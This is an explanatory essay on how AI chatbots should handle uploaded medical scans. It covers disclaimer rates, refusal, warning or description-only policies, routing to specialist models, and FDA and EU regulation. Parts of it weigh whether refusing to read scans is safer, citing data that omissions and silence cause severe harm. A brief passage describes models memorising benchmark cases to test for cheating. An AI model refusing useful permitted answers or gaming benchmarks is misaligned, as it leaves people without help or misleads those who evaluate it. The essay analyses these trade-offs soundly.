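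Sharma and colleagues report that the average disclaimer rate for all images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match the table. Averaging the rates for the 2023 models gives about 20%, as published, but doing the same for the 2025 models gives about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash used disclaimers so often. Disclaimers were still common in Google's models, although some other companies' models had stopped using them.

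Later studies also differ on how often models add disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but in only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave no disclaimers when answering questions with images. But in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Differences in prompts, model versions and definitions probably explain much of the variation.

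### Whether a warning changes anything

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of an error given a warning = odds of an error × P(warning | wrong answer) ÷ P(warning | right answer)

If every answer has the same warning, the probability of seeing it is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the warning doesn't change the odds that the answer is wrong. A warning is informative about a particular scan only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

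Models added disclaimers to some answers and not others, so researchers can check whether the dangerous answers had them. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared the share of answers with a disclaimer and the share of potentially harmful answers across ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the two were almost uncorrelated. Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers were more common on high-risk images, such as mammograms with suspicious features. A disclaimer might therefore help a patient judge how serious the case is likely to be, but the model has not necessarily misread a serious case.

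A uniform warning could still make people more cautious in general, if they notice it and believe it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice with no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in ordinary or bold type, or a disclaimer in a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some took the warning about AI as a sign of honesty, which increased their confidence. The study is small, and its main measure is doubtful because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one.

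Evidence on how people respond to disclaimers is mixed. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites work in which disclaimers alone had little effect, but also a study in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. The second result suggests that warnings could reduce the harm from false reassurance. But if every reading carried a warning and everyone obeyed it, every patient would see a doctor, including those whose scans the model had read correctly. This would be as safe as referring every case, but it would save doctors no more work.

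## Refusing, warning, or answering within set limits

A chatbot's developer has to decide what it does when someone uploads a scan. The chatbot could refuse to interpret the image, interpret it with a general warning, or describe it without naming a diagnosis. The developer could also limit it to tasks on which someone has measured its errors, or have it pass the image to a specialist imaging model. The best policy depends heavily on what people would do if they got no answer.

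Suppose a woman falls on her hand on a Friday evening. A small clinic X-rays her wrist but has nobody to read the image until Monday, so she uploads it to a chatbot. The wrist is broken, but the chatbot would miss the fracture.

| Policy | What she gets on Friday | Effect of the missed fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Advice based on her symptoms | None, because nobody has told her that the bone is intact |
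| Answer with a warning | "No fracture", and advice to see a doctor | She may use the hand all weekend |
| Describe only | "The bones look smooth and well aligned" | She will probably conclude that nothing is broken |
| Answer tested tasks only | A reading, if wrist fractures are on the list | She may use the hand all weekend, but the developer knows how often this happens |
| Pass to a specialist model | A fracture detector's result in plain language | She may use the hand all weekend, but the detector's maker knows how often this happens |

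### Refusing to read the scan

The main argument for refusal is that it works even if the model can't recognize its own errors. The chatbot only has to recognize that the image is a scan, and models do that well. Refusal is also easy to check, because a tester can upload 1,000 scans and count the replies that interpret them, without knowing what any of the scans shows. The woman loses very little from a refusal if she would have waited for Monday's reading anyway.

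A chatbot that refuses to read a patient's wrist X-ray can still ask whether her fingers are numb or her wrist looks bent, and send her to an emergency department if so. That advice can also be wrong, but she can check for herself the symptoms it is based on.

A blanket refusal also withholds every correct reading, and more readings would be correct as models improve. It may not prevent wrong readings either, because anyone ChatGPT or Claude turned away could go to a website built to interpret X-rays. When Arun and colleagues tested one such website and ChatGPT on bone tumors, the website was less accurate and more confident. And where radiologists are as scarce as in India, patients may have no radiologist's reading to wait for.

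### What silence can cost

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) estimated the harm of doing nothing as well as the harm that bad answers could do, which is all that most studies of medical AI count. They adapted 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

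The team tested 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out something important rather than recommending something dangerous.

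It's tempting to conclude that even the worst chatbot is better than a refusal, but a person whom a chatbot turns away may still see a doctor. Let s be the share who do, and assume that doctors make no severe errors. Then

potential for severe harm after a refusal = (1 − s) × 37%

If everyone who gets an answer follows it and sees nobody else, refusing is safer than the worst system when s is above 1 − 24.6/37, or 34%. It is safer than the best system only when s is above 1 − 2.9/37, or 92%. But if an answer makes no difference to who sees a doctor, the potential harm from answering is also multiplied by (1 − s), and answering is always safer than refusing. Much of the disagreement about refusal is therefore about whether an answer keeps people away from doctors. Many chatbot users in the KFF poll didn't follow up with a professional, but nobody knows how many would have done so if the chatbot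 had refused.

I would not apply these percentages to scans.

The NOHARM cases contained no images, and Wu and colleagues chose them partly for their clinical significance, which makes doing nothing more harmful. A patient with a normal X-ray isn't harmed if nobody reads it. The automated grader was also strict, and often counted advice as omitted when a reply implied it but didn't state it.

The case for answering is stronger when the user is a clinician. In the same paper, 101 physicians wrote better management plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, but they left out many of the model's good recommendations. If they had added everything the model suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's.

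Better systems strengthen the case for answering. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that requests more information and tests before settling on a diagnosis, and announced the study in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

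All of these cases were simulations. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they could consult in a hospital, and the study did not measure whether any patient would have done better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date. The scores are for final diagnoses, so they don't show how well the system reads a scan. Still, the system's approach of asking for more information before answering would carry over to scans. A chatbot could ask the woman for a side view of her wrist before giving any reading.

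### A warning or a bare description

Giving the reading with a warning preserves whatever benefit the reading has. If the chatbot had spotted the fracture, she could have kept the wrist still all weekend. An adult who knows that the software makes mistakes can decide how much weight to give it, but a warning that comes with every reading doesn't help her judge whether this one is wrong. It doesn't help her notice omissions either, because, as Wu and colleagues write, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

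Warnings also shift responsibility to the person reading them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is stronger for patients, who are much less able than hospitals to check a model's reading of a scan.

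Describing the image without diagnosing it seems like a sensible compromise. The chatbot would explain which bones are visible and what a radiologist looks for, and leave the conclusion to a professional. A doctor can check a description against the image point by point, which is harder with a bare diagnosis. This may be the best policy for teaching anatomy.

Allowing a model to describe a scan but not diagnose it is weak protection against misreading, because many of the worst errors are already in the description. GPT-5 diagnosed an inherited kidney disease because it had described cysts that weren't there, and removing the diagnosis would have left the cysts in the description. Patients also draw their own conclusions from descriptions. Anyone who searches for "a dark line crosses the end of the radius" will conclude that it means a fracture, and patients will take "smooth and well aligned"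 to mean that nothing is broken.

A safer option is to explain the radiologist's written report instead of the image. Even models from 2024 and 2025 did this well. This option can't help the woman before Monday, because her report doesn't exist yet.

### Answering only where somebody has measured the errors

The developer could instead publish a list of tasks the chatbot may perform, such as "fracture on a wrist X-ray, adults, two views", with its sensitivity and specificity on each. The chatbot would refer everything else. It could also refer any case on a listed task that scores below a cut-off on a validated confidence signal. This policy withholds far fewer useful answers than a blanket refusal, and the developer can add tasks as evidence comes in.

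A system that answers only a set list of requests still needs a way to decide whether a request is on the list. That is easier than deciding whether a particular reading is correct, since the type of scan, the body part and the question are usually clear, though the patient's age may not be. If a mother uploads her son's wrist X-ray and doesn't mention that he is nine, a system tested on adults may mistake his growth plates for fractures. Software that looks only for fractures can also answer accurately and still miss a bone tumor on the same X-ray.

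A developer could also loosen human oversight in stages. For example, an AI system for a simpler medical task, prescribing acne treatment without a doctor's visit, might choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

A simple rule gives an idea of how much such stages can establish. If a system makes no errors in n cases, then the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

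3 ÷ n

That is 3% after 100 patients without an error and 0.6% after 500. This may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm.

A scan-reading pilot should move to the next stage after a set number of diseased cases, not a set number of patients. If 1% of the uploaded scans show a tumor, 500 scans include about five tumors. A model that caught all five could still be missing up to 45% of tumors, because a model with that miss rate would have a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of finding five in a row. The pilot should also start again when the company replaces the model. Reviewing a weekly sample of decisions is riskier for scans than for choices of cream, because a doctor can correct a poor choice of cream a week later, but a missed stroke needs treatment sooner.

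### Passing the image to a specialist

A chatbot could send the image to a tested specialist imaging model, if one exists, and explain the result. On children's wrist X-rays, Haupt and colleagues' small specialist network ranked fractures well, while three general-purpose models from 2024 performed close to chance. The chatbot could also ask about symptoms and answer questions in plain language, which the specialist model can't do.

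When a chatbot uses a separate detector to read a scan, the weak point is the chatbot's explanation of the result. A fracture detector might return a probability of 0.12 for a patient's wrist, below its threshold. This means that the software found no sign of a fracture and checked for nothing else. A chatbot could easily turn this into "your wrist is fine", although the patient might have a torn ligament. Developers could prevent that by writing the wording of the result in advance and letting the chatbot write only the rest. They would still have to test the two systems together, since the detector's published accuracy doesn't cover the chatbot's choice of detector or its summary.

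Many specialist models are made for professionals. If a model's maker stated that radiologists would check its output, giving that output directly to a patient is a different use, with different risks and possibly different legal requirements.

### Intended use and the chatbot's exemption

In US law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. The maker of an app for finding fractures has declared a medical purpose, but the maker of a general assistant can argue that it never intended the assistant to diagnose anything, even if both products give the woman the same answer about the same X-ray. The company's marketing can undermine that argument. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's 2026 policies, stresses that intended use and marketing still drive the regulatory risk.

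US law also exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in nonbinding guidance dated January 29:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or certain signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
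- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans fails the first criterion. The FDA counts X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound as medical images, along with ordinary photographs if the software analyzes them for a medical purpose. Measuring something or identifying abnormal structures counts as analysis, so a developer can't gain the exemption by having the software describe an image without diagnosing it. Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third criterion. The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth, because the professional has too little time to check it.

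A chatbot that reads a patient's scan therefore can't use this exemption. But it needs one only if it is a device, which depends on its intended use, so a general chatbot may not be subject to rules that apply to a fracture app.

The guidance is more permissive about text. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews and finalizes it. The FDA would regulate the same software if it analyzed the image to produce the findings. This distinction is sensible because models have done much better on written reports than on images. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an expert named Lotter still raises the risk that the software makes a wrong recommendation and the professional doesn't catch it. Covington's *5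 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the new guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move toward deregulation.

European law also depends on the maker's intended purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines that purpose by the label, the instructions and the promotional material. As adopted, the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need such an assessment. The European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in late 2025. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces separate device regulations, which also depend on intended purpose.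 The maker of a general chatbot can make much the same argument in all of these places, that the product isn't intended for medical use.

### Checking a system that accepts anything

Closing this gap would leave regulators with the harder problem of testing such a system. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), these devices differ from older software in that they may accept open-ended inputs, perform many subtasks and give varying outputs to similar inputs, and many rely on another company's general-purpose model, whose workings the device maker may know little about.

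To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 140 patients who have the condition. Testing 100 different findings would therefore take about 14,000 diseased cases, and more to cover different scanners, age groups and question wordings. Wording matters, because every model's performance fell when Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

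Testers can reuse labeled cases for each new model, provided that developers haven't trained on them. Wu and colleagues kept part of their benchmark private for this reason. As a check, they had two models memorize the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, so this kind of cheating would be easy to spot.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's proposal for a "competency-based approach", which borrows from the way authorities examine and license clinicians. Examiners test a new radiologist on a sample of diseases and trust that someone who does well on the sample will do reasonably well on the rest. That trust is much less justified for current models, which can be good at detecting a breathing tube but very bad at judging its position. Regulators would need to test a model on a much denser sample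 of tasks, or license it for one task at a time.

The paper would also match scrutiny to risk, using two scales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first as how independently a function acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that tells the woman her wrist is intact only gives information, but the first scale could understate the risk because no professional reviews that information before she decides whether to use the hand.

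The Chamber, a business federation, supports using both scales. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and it wants the word "device" to exclude software outside the legal definition. That would leave the intended-use argument intact. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments offering varied advice. The discussion paper is not guidance and proposes no new policy. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

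### What the companies promise and test

OpenAI's position closely fits the intended-use argument. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and *ChatGPT Health lets you connect medical records to an AI* reports that the company's terms of service apply the same limit to all its services. Company executives repeated the point when the product became widely available in July 2026, but also argued that not everyone has access to care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a chatbot's reading may be the only one that people without a doctor get.

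OpenAI's July announcement includes no rule on whether ChatGPT should interpret a scan, but it does explain how the company tests health answers. Hundreds of physicians help write realistic scenarios and detailed scoring rubrics, which cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* adds that OpenAI wants answers to explain uncertainty without overstating confidence. Every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, the harder version of the test.

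These are good things to test, but the announcement gives no error rate for any kind of scan. A clear, cautious reply that recommends seeing a doctor could also score fairly high on a rubric for conversations even if it misreads the X-ray.

Other companies have set different limits. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required businesses that offered consumers medical guidance through Claude to have a qualified professional review it first. This requirement did not cover patients who uploaded scans to Claude directly. Google's developer terms in 2025 barred the use of Gemini in clinical practice. Google also removed some AI features from its search results after a *Guardian* investigation found inaccurate health answers, according to Çıtak (2026). In contrast, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, publicly invited people in October 2024 to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok. This invitation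 makes it harder to argue that Grok was not intended to read medical scans.

Any of these companies could make the choice between refusing and answering much easier by publishing its current model's sensitivity and specificity on the scans people upload most. It could do so without first settling whether its chatbot is a medical device.
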